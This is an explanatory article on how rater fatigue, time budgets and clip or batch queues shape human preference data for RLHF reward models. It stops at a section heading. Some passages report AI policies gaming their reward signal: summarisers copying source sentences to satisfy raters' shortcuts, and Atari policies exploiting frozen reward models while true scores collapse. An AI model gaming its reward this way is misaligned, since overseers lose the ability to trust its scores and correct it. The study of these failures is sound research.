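# Rater fatigue, time budgets and clip queues in human preference data for AI training

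## How human comparisons become a reward model

Human preference data are records of people choosing between two pieces of AI behaviour. A paid rater watches two short video clips, or reads two answers to the same question, and picks the better one. Developers use thousands of these choices to train a reward model, a separate model that scores any clip or answer. Those scores guide the training of the AI system itself, which researchers call the policy. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, traces its fame to the release of ChatGPT, though its early applications were mostly in control problems such as moving a simulated robot.

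Developers use comparisons when they can recognise what they want but can't write it down as a formula. For example, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, taught a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips with 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour to make. They asked people for comparisons rather than absolute scores because people gave comparisons more consistently.

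Raters do repetitive work. In the 2017 experiments, contractors judged several hundred to several thousand pairs for a single task. If their attention slips, any resulting errors go into the data with their other judgements.

### From two clips to a trained policy

In the 2017 set-up, software cuts two clips from the policy's behaviour, each one to two seconds long, and shows them to a rater, who chooses left, right, "tie" or "can't tell". If the rater chooses left, the database stores the pair with a weight of 1 on the left clip and 0 on the right. A tie puts half on each, and "can't tell" leaves no record. If a rater who has stopped concentrating chooses "can't tell", the project loses a few seconds, but if they guess, the database stores a label that looks the same as a careful one.

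The reward model scores each moment of a clip, and the sum is the clip's score. To connect scores with choices, Christiano and colleagues used the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. If $r_A$ and $r_B$ are the scores of the two clips, the chance that a rater prefers A is

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A}+e^{r_B}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A-r_B)}}$$

The last expression is the logistic function of the score difference. If the reward model gives clip A a score of 2.0 and clip B a score of 1.0, the difference is 1 and the formula predicts that raters will pick A 73% of the time. A difference of 0 gives 50%, a difference of 2 gives 88%, and a difference of 3 gives 95%. Scores of 102 and 101 would also give 73%, because only the difference enters the formula. The scores therefore don't show whether both clips are good or both are bad. The preference data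 has the same limitation. Lambert points out that the "chosen" answer only has to beat the alternative on the screen, and both may be wrong.

Training consists of adjusting the reward model until its predictions fit the stored choices. The measure of misfit is the cross-entropy loss, which for one comparison is

$$L = -\left[\mu_A \log P(A \succ B) + \mu_B \log P(B \succ A)\right]$$

where $\mu_A$ and $\mu_B$ are the weights in the database. In the example, if the rater picked A, the loss is $-\log 0.73$, or 0.31. If the rater picked B, it is $-\log 0.27$, or 1.31. Each label pushes the two scores apart or together, and the push is proportional to the probability that the model had given to the other choice: 0.27 in the first case and 0.73 in the second. An unexpected label pulls nearly three times as hard as an expected one, and a slip on an easy pair is about as unexpected as a label can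 be. Christiano and colleagues softened this by assuming that a rater answers at random 10% of the time, however obvious the pair.

The policy then learns by trial and error, using the reward model's scores in place of human judgments. In the 2017 experiments, these steps repeated in a loop, with raters comparing clips of the policy's new behaviour and their choices updating the reward model.

Language models follow the same recipe, with answers in place of clips. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, asked raters to pick the best of four texts and trained the policy on the reward model's score minus a penalty:

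$$R(x,y) = r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\rho(y \mid x)}$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y$ the answer, $\pi$ the policy in training, $\rho$ the original language model and $\beta$ the strength of the penalty. The penalty keeps the policy from drifting into kinds of text the reward model was not trained on. For summarisation, 60,000 human labels were used for two million training episodes, or about 33 automatic scores per label. If raters make a mistake often enough for the reward model to learn it, the reward model repeats it across this much larger number of scores.

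Reward models have since taken other forms. *A Comprehensive Survey of Reward Models* (Zhong, Shen and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes models that output a number, models that write a judgement in words, and methods that skip the separate model and train the policy directly on the preferred answers. All of them still use pairs of answers in which one is marked as preferred. *RightDiff* (2026), a model that writes its judgements, used about 109,000 preference pairs, and its developers tested it on two standard benchmarks of pairwise choices.

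### Accuracy and agreement

Developers test a reward model on comparisons held out from training. Its accuracy is the share in which it scores the preferred item higher. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025) formally defines accuracy with ties counted as half correct. Random guessing would score 50%. *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models* (2022) reports accuracies from about 57% to 67% on a well-known set of comparisons between summaries.

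Those numbers look better when compared with rater agreement, the share of comparisons on which two people judging the same pair make the same choice. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), which produced those summary comparisons, raters agreed with each other 72% of the time and with the researchers 73% of the time. Where three raters had judged the same pair, their most common choice matched the researchers' 77% of the time, up from 72% for a single rater. In Ziegler and colleagues' study, each item had four options, so chance agreement was 25%. The researchers in that study agreed with each other about 60% of the time, and with the contractors 46% of the time on one summary task and 38% on sentiment.

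The accuracy of human raters can be estimated from how often they agree. *TripScore* (2025), a study of travel planning, found 71.7% agreement between human judges choosing among three options, and estimated from this that a typical judge was right about 84% of the time. With two options, the same method gives an accuracy of about 83% for 72% agreement. The method assumes that raters err independently and that wrong choices fall evenly across the options. If every rater leans towards the longer answer, their errors are not independent, and agreement rises without any gain in accuracy.

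Held-out accuracy has the same weakness when the test labels come from the same raters as the training labels. If the raters got 830 of 1,000 test comparisons right, a reward model that always ranked the truly better item higher would score 83%. If 100 of the 170 wrong labels came from one shared habit, such as favouring length, a model that had learned both the truth and the habit would match 930 labels and score 93%, even though it is the worse model.

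Labellers make mistakes with other kinds of data too. *TamilEOT* (2026), which presents a dataset for detecting when a speaker on a Tamil phone call has finished, estimates that 97.1% of its test labels are right and warns that a score much above that would mean agreeing with labeller error. The estimate is based on one listener's check of 197 clips, and three of those checks also turned out to be wrong.

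Ziegler and colleagues saw something close to the shared habit. Their summarisation models learned to copy whole sentences from the source text, and raters preferred the results even to summaries written by people. One explanation the researchers offer is that some raters checked for copying as a quick way to confirm that a summary was accurate. If so, training had rewarded the models for passing that quick check. The team called it "perilous" to evaluate a model with the same pool of people who trained it.

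A reward model's accuracy at predicting preferences is still useful. In the simulated control tasks of *ResponseRank* (2025), more accurate reward models generally led to better policies. But the labels there came from the task's true reward, so accuracy measured agreement with that reward. With human preferences, accuracy is less closely tied to policy quality. *Pre-Trained Policy Discriminators are General Reward Models* (2025) describes two reward models that predicted preferences about equally well, but one was notably better for training a policy.

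### Fatigue and its look-alikes

In preference labelling, fatigue is a loss of attention or care that comes from continued work. Holgado, Sanabria and Place (2026), in *Do All Paths Lead to Mental Fatigue*, give the usual definition, a feeling of tiredness or lack of energy after prolonged mental effort, but argue that researchers infer it too readily. Researchers commonly give people a long, demanding task and watch for a decline, a method that Mangin, Audiffren and colleagues (2022), in *A plausible link between the time-on-task effect and the sequential task effect*, describe as the time-on-task protocol. Holgado and colleagues object that boredom, sleepiness, low motivation or too little reward for the effort can produce the same decline. In their own experiments, people worked until their performance fell below a hidden threshold, which took from 9 to 120 minutes, and boredom was more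 prominent in the participants' accounts than any other feeling.

A rater in a hurry spends less time on an item than it needs, perhaps because of pay or a timer. Unlike fatigue, hurry can affect labels from the first minute of a sitting, and rest wouldn't fix it. A bored rater is still able to pay attention but sees little reason to, so a more interesting task might help where a break would not. Both can occur alongside fatigue, and a drop in label quality isn't enough by itself to identify the cause.

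Practice can hide fatigue because people get faster as they learn a task. Steinborn, Flehmig and colleagues (2010), in *Differential effects of prolonged work on performance measures in self-paced speed tests*, had 100 people do mental additions and compare each result with another number for about 50 minutes, then repeat the session a week later. In the first session, the average response time fell from 1,399 to 1,195 milliseconds between the first and last quarters, while the error rate stayed near 2.4%. Neither measure showed fatigue, but response times became more uneven, with more very slow responses towards the end. In the second session, when people had less left to learn, errors rose from 1.4% to 1.9%. The rise was small, and the task was arithmetic with known answers rather than preference labelling, but the study shows how a team that tracks only average speed could miss fatigue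 in new raters.

Then there is real disagreement. Two rested, careful raters may want different things from an answer, and neither has made an error. Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, offer a way to keep these sources apart. They split the error in a label into three parts:

$$\epsilon_{ijt} = \beta_j + \rho_i + \sigma_{ijt}$$

Here $\beta_j$ is the difficulty of item $j$, $\rho_i$ is the stable tendency of rater $i$, and $\sigma_{ijt}$ is anything particular to that rater on that occasion, such as distraction, hunger or fatigue. For tasks without a single right answer, the model includes another term for lasting differences in how people interpret an item. Analysts often treat $\sigma_{ijt}$ as random noise, which would be a mistake if tired raters took the same shortcuts.

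Chew and colleagues tried the scheme on a language task in which four people judged whether one sentence follows from another. Errors varied most between items (standard deviation 0.74 on the model's scale), then between raters (0.30) and between trials (0.22). The two rounds of judging were two months apart, so the trial figure can't isolate the effect of tiredness within a sitting.

Asking the same rater again helps separate a lapse from a settled view, but only up to a point. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) found a person who had scored the same exchange of greetings 10, 50 and 100 out of 100 on three occasions. They attribute the variation to a lack of any preference about the greeting, rather than to fatigue, and think the person gave a number because the task required one. They also note that a perfectly consistent rater can still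 judge the wrong thing, for instance by always taking "helpful" to mean "informative" when the developer meant something broader.

### Rater time as the scarce input

A computer can generate far more clips and answers than people can judge. A set of $N$ clips contains $N(N-1)/2$ possible pairs, so 1,000 clips make 499,500 pairs. At four seconds per pair, one person would need about 555 hours to judge them all. *Beyond Pairwise Feedback* (2026) describes the usual solution: fix the number of comparisons for each round of training and leave the rest unjudged.

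In 2017, the cost of human time was already comparable to that of computing. Contractors in the game and robot experiments took three to five seconds per comparison, and a run needed between 30 minutes and five hours of their time. Christiano and colleagues estimated that 5,000 labels for an Atari game cost about $36 in labour at the US minimum wage, compared with about $25 for computing. For language models, Lambert estimates that a single human preference costs a dollar or more in 2026, sometimes over ten dollars, while one from an AI judge costs less than a cent. AI judges have therefore taken over much of the work, but not all of it, and only the companies that train the latest models know what mix they use.

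A project with a limited number of rater hours has to decide who judges which item and how long they spend on each item and in each sitting, and estimate how much error the labels will contain. These choices affect one another. Raters who spend four seconds on each comparison produce 900 labels an hour, and doubling the time to eight seconds reduces that to 450. The slower pace is better only if the extra care removes enough error to make up for having half as many labels.

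## How clips were queued for raters in the first game and robot experiments

In the 2017 experiments, raters compared clips while the policy was still learning. The training run produced the clips and depended on raters being available to judge them.

Christiano and colleagues ran the training loop as three separate programs: one trained the policy, another sent pairs of clips to raters, and the last updated the reward model. The programs didn't wait for each other, so the policy kept changing while raters looked at clips of its earlier behavior.

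The robot gathered experience much faster than a person could judge it. According to OpenAI's announcement of the work, *Learning from human preferences* (2017), the robot that learned backflips built up about 70 hours of simulated experience during less than an hour of a person's time. Training used 900 comparisons, so there were nearly five minutes of experience for each one, of which the rater saw about three seconds.

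Christiano and colleagues found that collecting all the labels in advance, which would have made scheduling much easier, worked poorly. They tested this with synthetic labels, which come from a program that always picks the clip with more of the task's true reward. In the table-tennis game Pong, the policy sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, so it repeated the same volley endlessly. The early labels covered only the situations that an untrained policy got into, and the reward model had to extrapolate to the rest.

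### Choosing which pairs to show

The software drew ten times as many pairs of clips as raters would see. To choose among them, the team trained three reward models, each on a different random resample of the labels, and used all three to predict the winner of every pair. The team then sent raters the pairs whose predictions varied most.

Suppose the three models give the left clip a 90%, 50% and 10% chance of winning. The variance of those predictions is about 0.11, which makes the pair a strong candidate to send to a rater. If all three give it 50%, the variance is zero and the pair is unlikely to reach a rater, even though 50% is the most uncertain prediction a model can make. Models trained on overlapping labels should disagree where those labels don't settle which clip is better, so a new label there should improve them. A pair that all three put at 50% may be a tie.

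Christiano and colleagues compared choosing clips by disagreement with choosing them at random, and found that choosing by disagreement made performance worse in some tasks. They used synthetic labels for the test, 700 per run for the robots and 5,500 for the Atari games. They called the disagreement method a crude approximation and suggested that future systems estimate how much each answer would be worth.

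Later projects stopped using the three-model method to choose clips. In *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, a follow-up by some of the same researchers, Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018) picked clips uniformly at random because the method had brought no improvement and had slowed down the reward model's updates. Rahtz, who rebuilt the 2017 system in the public repository *learning from human preferences*, also found in early experiments that training succeeded more often with random selection.

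The evidence is mixed. *B-Pref* (2021), a benchmark with simulated raters, compared selection methods on a four-legged walking robot, with ten runs per method. Choosing uncertain pairs, including by disagreement, beat random selection in that test.

Hu, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Query-Policy Misalignment in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, offer an explanation for the disappointing results. A label can improve the reward model in situations the policy no longer encounters, which does little to improve the policy. In their simple navigation task, both random and disagreement-based selection often picked clips from places the current policy seldom visited. Restricting the choice to recent clips improved learning. On walking tasks, drawing even 20% of the pairs from the policy's whole history made the results worse.

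Hu and colleagues make a good case for fresh clips, but it only partly fits the 2017 result. Christiano and colleagues say in the conference version of their paper that they drew candidates from the policy's latest behaviour, so they were already doing much of what Hu and colleagues recommend. Rahtz suggests another possibility, that the most uncertain pairs are strange ones and crowd out the common situations a policy needs to handle.

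Simulated raters also can't test how the choice of pairs affects people's time and fatigue. In *B-Pref*, the simulated rater declared more ties among the uncertain pairs than among pairs chosen in other ways. A program settles a near-tie instantly, but a person would probably need longer and might find many in a row more tiring. If so, disagreement-based selection takes extra rater time that the 2017 comparison with random selection left out.

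### The label schedule and the buffer

Each Atari run began with 500 comparisons of clips from an untrained policy moving at random. The team trained the reward model on these comparisons before using it to train the policy, to reduce the risk that a bad reward model would lead the policy into behavior that further training couldn't undo. In the robot experiments, a quarter of all comparisons came from this opening stage.

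After that, the team requested labels at a falling rate. For Atari, the rate after $T$ steps of training was roughly proportional to

$$\frac{5{,}000{,}000}{T+5{,}000{,}000}$$

At 5 million steps the labeling rate was half its starting value, and at 45 million it was a tenth. The robot tasks used the same formula with 2 million in place of 5 million. The declining rate gave the reward model a good start while saving some labels for the new situations a more skilled policy would reach. With human raters, the team could follow the schedule only approximately because contractors worked at uneven rates.

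The falling rate of label requests may not have mattered much to the policy. *B-Pref* compared constant, falling and rising schedules with the same total number of perfect simulated labels. In most tasks, neither the falling nor the rising schedule did much better than the constant one. Rahtz requested labels at a constant rate and still used human comparisons to train a policy that kept level with other cars in the driving game Enduro.

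The labeling schedule affected the workload considerably. An Atari run took about a day, and about 5,000 of its 5,500 human labels came after the opening stage. If training ran at a steady pace for 50 million steps, the schedule would have required roughly 700 labels an hour at the start and 70 at the end. These rates are derived from the schedule, not measured from contractors' work. Near the end of a run, a single rater taking four seconds per comparison would work almost 13 times as fast as the schedule required.

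For the Atari games, the reward model trained on only the last 3,000 labels. Christiano and colleagues set this limit so that new labels would still affect the model after many had accumulated. The reward model typically processed one label for every ten steps of the policy's training, so a pass through all 3,000 took 30,000 steps. At that pace, most labels, including any mistaken ones, would be used hundreds of times before newer ones replaced them or the run ended.

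One person rating at three to five seconds per comparison could replace the whole buffer of 3,000 labels in 2.5 to about 4 hours, provided that clips were always available. This estimate is also calculated, and a contractor who kept to the schedule would have taken far longer. With 5,500 labels on the planned schedule, the oldest of the last 3,000 would date from before the 10-millionth step of a 50-million-step run. But if one person did rate without pause for an afternoon, the reward model would learn from that person alone, and no older labels would balance any misunderstanding of the task or decline in care over those hours.

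### When the server ran out of clips

Contractors booked a slot, opened a web page and judged one pair of clips after another. Occasionally the server had no pairs left, and they got an error message. According to their instructions, this was normal and they should wait a minute and refresh the page. If no clips appeared for more than a couple of minutes, they should message someone on the team on Slack.

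Christiano and colleagues don't report how often this happened, how long the waits lasted or what caused them. A falling request rate could produce such gaps by itself, since a rater late in the run can easily answer requests faster than they arrive. Slow video production could also cause them. In *rl-teacher*, the open-source release of the system, a blank screen means a clip isn't ready to display. The documentation advises people to wait a few minutes and refresh, or to click "can't tell" and move on.

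That second piece of advice makes the records harder to interpret. The 2017 Atari contractors were told to avoid "can't tell" unless they were truly confused, so a rise in its use might have indicated confusion or fading attention. Once people also use the button to skip a missing video, a rise could just mean that the server was slow.

*rl-teacher* does not start training the policy until someone has labelled the opening batch, which is 175 pairs in the documented example. Rahtz's version took about an hour to collect its first 500 labels. A full Enduro run took about two and a half hours, or half an hour with saved labels from an earlier run. Rahtz names labelling speed as the main bottleneck.

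Rahtz's queues are designed to lose clips rather than labels, because a clip is easy to replace while a label takes a person several seconds. The policy's program adds a clip to the queue only if the queue is empty, and otherwise discards the clip and carries on. Between questions, the rating program spends half a second collecting any clips that have arrived and stores them in its own database, from which it picks pairs at random. It will stop and wait rather than lose a label.

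### Why human labels did worse than synthetic ones

On most of the Atari games, human labels trained policies about as well as the same number of synthetic labels, or slightly worse. Often, 5,500 human labels worked about as well as 3,300 synthetic ones. On the robot tasks, human labels ranged from half as efficient as synthetic ones to equally efficient, except with a four-legged robot called Ant. Human labels worked better for Ant, apparently because the instructions told raters to prefer clips in which the robot was standing upright.

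In their preprint, Christiano and colleagues suggest three possible reasons for the shortfall on Atari: raters made errors, contractors labelling the same run were inconsistent with each other, and contractors worked at uneven rates, which concentrated the labels in narrow parts of the state space (the range of situations the policy can get into). The conference version omits this passage.

Uneven rating rates harm training even if every label is correct. At the end of an Atari run, the schedule calls for about 70 labels an hour. A contractor who rates at full speed for one hour, with the server supplying enough clips, produces 900 labels. That is almost 13 hours' worth, all based on the policy's behavior during that hour. If nobody rates for the next 12 hours, the total still matches the schedule, but the policy spends those hours in situations that no one has judged.

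The team attributed the irregular training curve for Hopper, the one-legged robot, to a contractor who had departed from the usual labelling schedule. Kaufmann, Ball and colleagues cite this case in *On the Challenges and Practices of Reinforcement Learning from Real Human Feedback* as an example of the delays that learning algorithms need to cope with. However, this was a single run, and nobody repeated it with the same labels at an even pace.

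The team didn't test the three explanations separately. They had only one human-labelled run per game and three per synthetic condition, so some of the gap may be chance. The first explanation would cover errors by tired raters, but also misread clips and wrong key presses. Some difficulties were unrelated to the raters' state. Human-trained policies never beat the first level of the game Q*bert, and the researchers suspected that short clips of it were hard to follow.

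Synthetic labels are also an imperfect standard for judging human ones. Metcalf, Sarabia and colleagues compared crowdsourced labels with synthetic ones on three simulated tasks, in which a figure had to stand, walk or run. They found that synthetic labels were a good substitute only in some circumstances, and that the two kinds of label could lead to similarly good policies without agreeing closely. Disagreement with synthetic labels is therefore weak evidence that human labels are making the policy worse.

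### Labelling in visits every six hours

Ibarz and colleagues instead divided training into 500 rounds of 100,000 steps and picked clips at random from each round. Synthetic labels came immediately after every round. Human raters labelled about every six hours, after around 12 rounds (1.2 million steps), so a batch of pairs was already waiting when they started.

The full schedule had 500 labels at the beginning and 6,300 during training, with the same falling rate as in 2017. From this one can derive the size of each batch. Adding up the rate between steps $a$ and $b$, both in millions, gives

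$$n(a,b) = 6300 \times \frac{\ln\left(\frac{b+5}{a+5}\right)}{\ln 11}$$

where $\ln 11$ comes from the whole run, since 55 divided by 5 is 11. The team converted labels into human time at 750 an hour, or 4.8 seconds each. The table applies both figures to visits exactly 12 rounds apart. It shows the planned load and is not a log of actual sittings.

| Visit | Training steps covered (millions) | Labels | Rating time |
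|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 0 to 1.2 | 565 | 45 minutes |
| 5th | 4.8 to 6.0 | 303 | 24 minutes |
| 10th | 10.8 to 12.0 | 192 | 15 minutes |
| 20th | 22.8 to 24.0 | 111 | 9 minutes |
| Last 12 rounds | 48.8 to 50.0 | 58 | under 5 minutes |

The run would last about 250 hours and need 8.4 hours of rating after the opening batch. If one person did all the rating, their longest sitting would be about 45 minutes. That would give them much less time to tire than an afternoon of rating on the 2017 server, although a rater who had already spent the day on other labelling work could start tired.

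The drawback is that clips wait an average of about three hours, or 600,000 training steps, to be rated. A clip from just after one visit waits six hours for the next. Between rounds, the reward model continues to train, but only on labels it already has.

Ibarz and colleagues also kept every label instead of only the last 3,000. By the end of the run, the 58 labels from the last labeling session make up less than 1% of the 6,800 collected, and the reward model is trained on samples drawn equally from all of them. Half of the 6,300 scheduled labels come from the first 11.6 million steps. A single late session therefore has little immediate effect on the reward model, whether its labels are good or bad.

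Batches arrived on a fixed plan, so uneven labelling rates should have been much less of a problem than in 2017. Human labels still did clearly worse than synthetic ones in three of the nine games. The researchers attributed this mostly to what raters were trying to teach. In Pong and Breakout, for instance, raters cared more about hitting the ball than about scoring. In Montezuma's Revenge they penalised deaths, which the game's score ignores, and the policy became passive. That game was also unusually sensitive to labelling mistakes, which the team estimated at 5% to 10% of human labels. The two studies used different learning algorithms, and Ibarz and colleagues also gave the policy demonstrations by an expert player. We therefore can't tell from the comparison how much pacing contributed in 2017, though it suggests that a steady queue wouldn't have closed the whole gap between human and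 synthetic labels.

### Empty queues and stale labels

A queue fails if it runs empty and leaves raters idle, or if it holds clips for so long that the policy has changed before the labels arrive. Preventing one problem tends to cause the other. A large store of waiting pairs keeps raters busy, but each new pair has to wait until raters have labeled the earlier ones. If 450 pairs are waiting and a rater takes four seconds on each, the newest waits half an hour. At the pace of the backflip run, the robot gains about 35 hours of experience in that time.

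A correct label stays correct as it goes stale. If the left clip was better when the policy produced it, it is still better six hours later. But the label is somewhat less useful, because the policy may no longer behave as it did in the clips, and the reward model lacks information about what the policy does now.

Ibarz and colleagues showed what can happen when new labels stop altogether by freezing reward models from successful runs and training new policies on them from scratch. In Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, the new policies did much worse than those whose reward models had kept learning. The new policies exploited loopholes in the frozen models, and their scores from those models rose while their real game scores collapsed. When labelling continued during training, raters could mark such behaviour as bad soon after it appeared, and the team saw no lasting exploitation.

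Six hours without new labels is much milder than a permanent freeze, but the policy can still spend that time exploiting a loophole before anyone can object. Most of the experiments used synthetic labels, which arrived after every round, and the team didn't vary the interval between human visits. The experiments therefore don't show how long a gap is safe, which probably depends on how fast the policy is changing.

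Kaufmann and colleagues point out that when items come in a fixed order, tired raters may give the later ones worse labels. In the 2017 system, the order followed the policy's training, so a rater at the end of a long sitting would be labelling the newest behaviour, for which the reward model had the fewest labels. A decline in label quality would also be hard to detect because the clips themselves were changing. A rater who seemed less consistent after three hours might be tired, or might be comparing nearly equal moves by two skilled policies. Kaufmann and colleagues knew of no study that had measured fatigue in this kind of training.

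## How language-model projects hand out comparisons in batches

The first language-model projects kept the live queue used in the game experiments. In Ziegler and colleagues' summarisation runs, raters at the labelling company Scale AI judged new summaries while the policy was still training. The software kept at least 1,000 requests waiting for them. If labels fell behind schedule, training paused until the raters caught up, whereas in 2017 the contractors had sometimes had to wait.

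The schedule again asked for most labels early. After $n$ of $N$ training episodes, each consisting of one prompt and one answer, the number of labels due was

$$l(n) = L_0 + (L - L_0)\left[1 - \left(1 - \frac{n}{N}\right)^2\right]$$

where $L_0$ is the size of the opening set and $L$ the total. Half of the labels after the opening set came due in the first 29% of training. But the reward model didn't learn from each label as it arrived. The team retrained it 19 times, at evenly spaced label counts, so in a run with 60,000 labels up to about 3,000 could pile up between retrainings. Collection was live, but learning already happened in batches.

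Ziegler and colleagues had trouble collecting labels while the model trained. Sampling, labelling and training ran as one system, so a bug anywhere broke the whole run, and they couldn't easily work on one piece at a time. Scale AI also had to check quality quickly. By the time it identified a poor rater, some of that rater's labels might already have trained the reward model, and the team often noticed a drop in quality only after a run had ended. The researchers say this delay is partly why they missed the raters' habit of rewarding copied sentences.

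Raters also had no way to stop a run. A bug once reversed the sign of the reward while the researchers slept, and the policy learned to write the sexually explicit text that raters had been told to mark lowest. The team later suggested giving raters something like the cord Toyota's assembly workers can pull to halt the line.

The proposed remedy was to collect a batch of labels, train the reward model on it, freeze that model while the policy trains, and then sample the next batch from the new policy. This makes the labels staler. On Reddit summaries, raters preferred a policy trained with live labels 71% of the time over one trained only on labels for the original model's answers. On simpler style tasks there was no clear difference. The test compared live labels with labels that were never refreshed, so it doesn't show how much a team loses by refreshing them every few weeks.

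*Learning to summarize from human feedback*, a project that included several of the same researchers, switched entirely to batches. It trained each reward model on all the labels collected by then, about 10,800 for the first and about 41,900 for the second. Raters agreed with researchers much more than before, but the researchers had also started training raters closely and answering their questions in a chat room, so the improvement can't all be attributed to batching.

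### One batch, step by step

A batch starts with prompts and answers. The summarisation team drew summaries from current and earlier policies and from people, choosing the mix as it went. In *Llama 2* (2023), Meta's report on its chat models, raters wrote the prompts themselves, and the answers came from two variants of the model, which made the pairs more diverse.

The project then decides who judges what. In a book on the subject, Lambert asks whether the person who wrote a prompt should also judge the answers, a question inspired by the researcher John Schulman. Lambert notes that separating the two jobs might reduce flattery in the trained model but would make live conversations impractical.

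Most summary comparisons went to a single rater. Using three raters per pair gave more reliable labels, but 64,800 labels would then have covered only 21,600 pairs. The team compromised by drawing 10% to 20% of each rater's questions from a shared pool. Ziegler and colleagues had sent 5% of queries to five raters each, so 25 of every 120 labels went to those queries.

When several raters judge the same comparisons, a team can estimate how reliable each rater is without knowing the right answers. Chhan, Novoseller and Lawhern (2024), in *Crowd-PrefRL*, code each choice as +1 or −1 and measure how the raters' choices vary together. Raters whose choices fit the common pattern get more weight in a vote. In simulated crowds of 7 to 15 raters, the weighted vote usually beat a simple majority, especially when some raters were much worse than others. The method assumes that raters err independently,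 so people who took the same shortcut when tired could look reliable. Chhan and colleagues also point out that public preference datasets typically don't have both rater identifiers and several labels per item, which makes this check hard for outsiders.

Shuffling which answer appears on which side stops a habit of picking the left one from favouring either model. Both Ziegler and colleagues and *Llama 2* did this in their final evaluations. Shuffling the sequence of comparisons spreads a rater's errors across the models, so that a change in error rate during the day doesn't look like a difference between them. Suppose two new models each truly beat an old one 70% of the time, and a rater's flip rate, the chance of recording the reverse of their careful choice, rises from 10% in the morning to 20% in the afternoon. If the rater judges one model in the morning and the other in the afternoon,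 the recorded win rates are 66% and 62%. If the comparisons are shuffled together, both come out at about 64%, still below the true 70%.

*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes an Anthropic project in which raters chatted with a model, chose between two replies at each turn and continued from the one they chose. A typical conversation held about four comparisons. These can't be fully shuffled because each one follows from the rater's previous choice. A careless choice therefore affects what the rater sees next as well as the label itself.

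The team can inspect each batch of labels before retraining. Meta set aside 1,000 comparisons from each batch for testing. The summarisation team included the same kind of comparison in most batches, an early model's summaries against human-written ones, and tracked how often raters preferred each. The rate stayed roughly constant, which is decent evidence that raters' standards didn't shift much between batches. It is little help in detecting changes within a day, because it pools all raters' work at all hours.

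### When five people supply half the data

For *WebGPT*, Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021) trained a model to answer questions using a web browser. They hired 56 contractors, 10 through the freelancing site Upwork and 46 through the labelling company Surge AI, and collected about 21,500 comparisons. Each comparison took about 10 minutes because raters had to read two answers and their references. Raters agreed with the researchers 74% of the time and with each other 73%, counting a tie against a definite choice as half an agreement. These rates are close to the agreement rates for short summaries.

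The top five contractors provided about half the data, counting both comparisons and demonstrations of how to use the browser. They averaged 10% each, while the other 51 averaged about 1%. If the same split held for comparisons alone, each of the five made about 2,150 on average, which would take about 360 hours, or nine full-time weeks.

Suppose one of the five gets tired and their error rate rises from 20% to 30% throughout. The error rate of the whole dataset rises by one percentage point. The same decline in one of the other 51 raises it by a tenth of a point. The effective number of raters expresses this more generally:

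$$N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{1}{\sum_i w_i^2}$$

where $w_i$ is rater $i$'s share of the labels. With the shares above it is about 18, and it would be lower if shares were uneven within the two groups. For averaging out personal quirks, then, 56 contractors were worth at most about 18 who did equal amounts.

Random assignment spreads a tired rater's labels across topics and model versions, so other people's labels on similar items partly correct the mistakes. If the rater handles most of one topic, or does most of their work in the project's last week, the reward model's training data contains far fewer labels from other people to offset those mistakes.

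These calculations don't show that the five raters got tired, and the raters who do the most comparisons are also the most practised. At Anthropic, roughly 20 people had produced about 80% of the data, and the team kept on those who wrote the most sophisticated and varied conversations. It didn't select for agreement, and its researchers agreed with the crowdworkers only about 63% of the time.

Nakano and colleagues surveyed contractors who had completed at least 32 tasks and received 41 responses. The vast majority enjoyed the work, but a significant minority found it repetitive, so boredom is at least as plausible a concern as fatigue.

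A rater who spends 10 minutes on each comparison makes six an hour, while someone judging clips at four seconds each makes about 900. One bad hour therefore spoils very few labels, but an eight-hour day yields only 48 comparisons, too few to tell whether the rater's judgments got worse towards the end.

### Weekly rounds and changing models

Anthropic and Meta both shortened the cycle to about a week. In the last phase of the Anthropic project, raters made 22,000 comparisons over about five weeks, using models that the team retrained roughly weekly. To test whether the newer data helped, Bai and colleagues trained one policy on 44,000 comparisons from the original model and another on an equally large mixture from three stages of the project. Crowdworkers clearly preferred the second policy. The mixture also included answers that a reward model had selected as good, so weekly updating wasn't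 the only difference.

Meta collected 14 weekly batches, which grew from 5,561 comparisons to 249,356 as more raters joined and experienced ones sped up. The last four batches contain 55% of the 1.4 million total, whereas the earlier schedules placed most labeling at the start. If Meta's raters had tired over the project, their fatigue would have affected the largest batches.

If agreement fell in the final week, a team couldn't tell whether the raters were tired or the comparisons had become harder. In Meta's project, the average conversation grew from 547 to 1,008 tokens (words or pieces of words) between the first and last batches. Meta had also asked raters to start with simple prompts and move on to harder ones, and raters marked many more pairs as nearly equal as the models improved. Bai and colleagues saw a similar trend: their final reward model predicted raters' choices 74% of the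 time on the earliest data but 67% on the latest.

The designs compare as follows.

| Design | Freshness of labels | Who waits | Order of work and model version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Live clip queue, 2017 | Fresh if raters keep up | Raters, when clips run out | Closely tied |
| Live text queue, Ziegler and colleagues | Up to about 1,000 requests behind | Training, when labels run short | Closely tied |
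| Large batches, *Learning to summarize from human feedback* | Ageing until the next batch | Raters, possibly, between batches | Tied between batches, mixed within them |
| Weekly rounds, Bai and colleagues and *Llama 2* | About a week old | Raters, while a model writes its reply | Tied from week to week |

Anthropic weakened the link shown in the last row by running several model versions at once, so that raters could encounter older and newer ones in the same week.

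Batches may also remove some unplanned breaks. The 2017 queue sometimes emptied, so raters had to pause, but a batch of several thousand comparisons never runs out during a sitting. How long a rater works without a break then depends on the rater and the terms of employment.

### Crowd tools for clips

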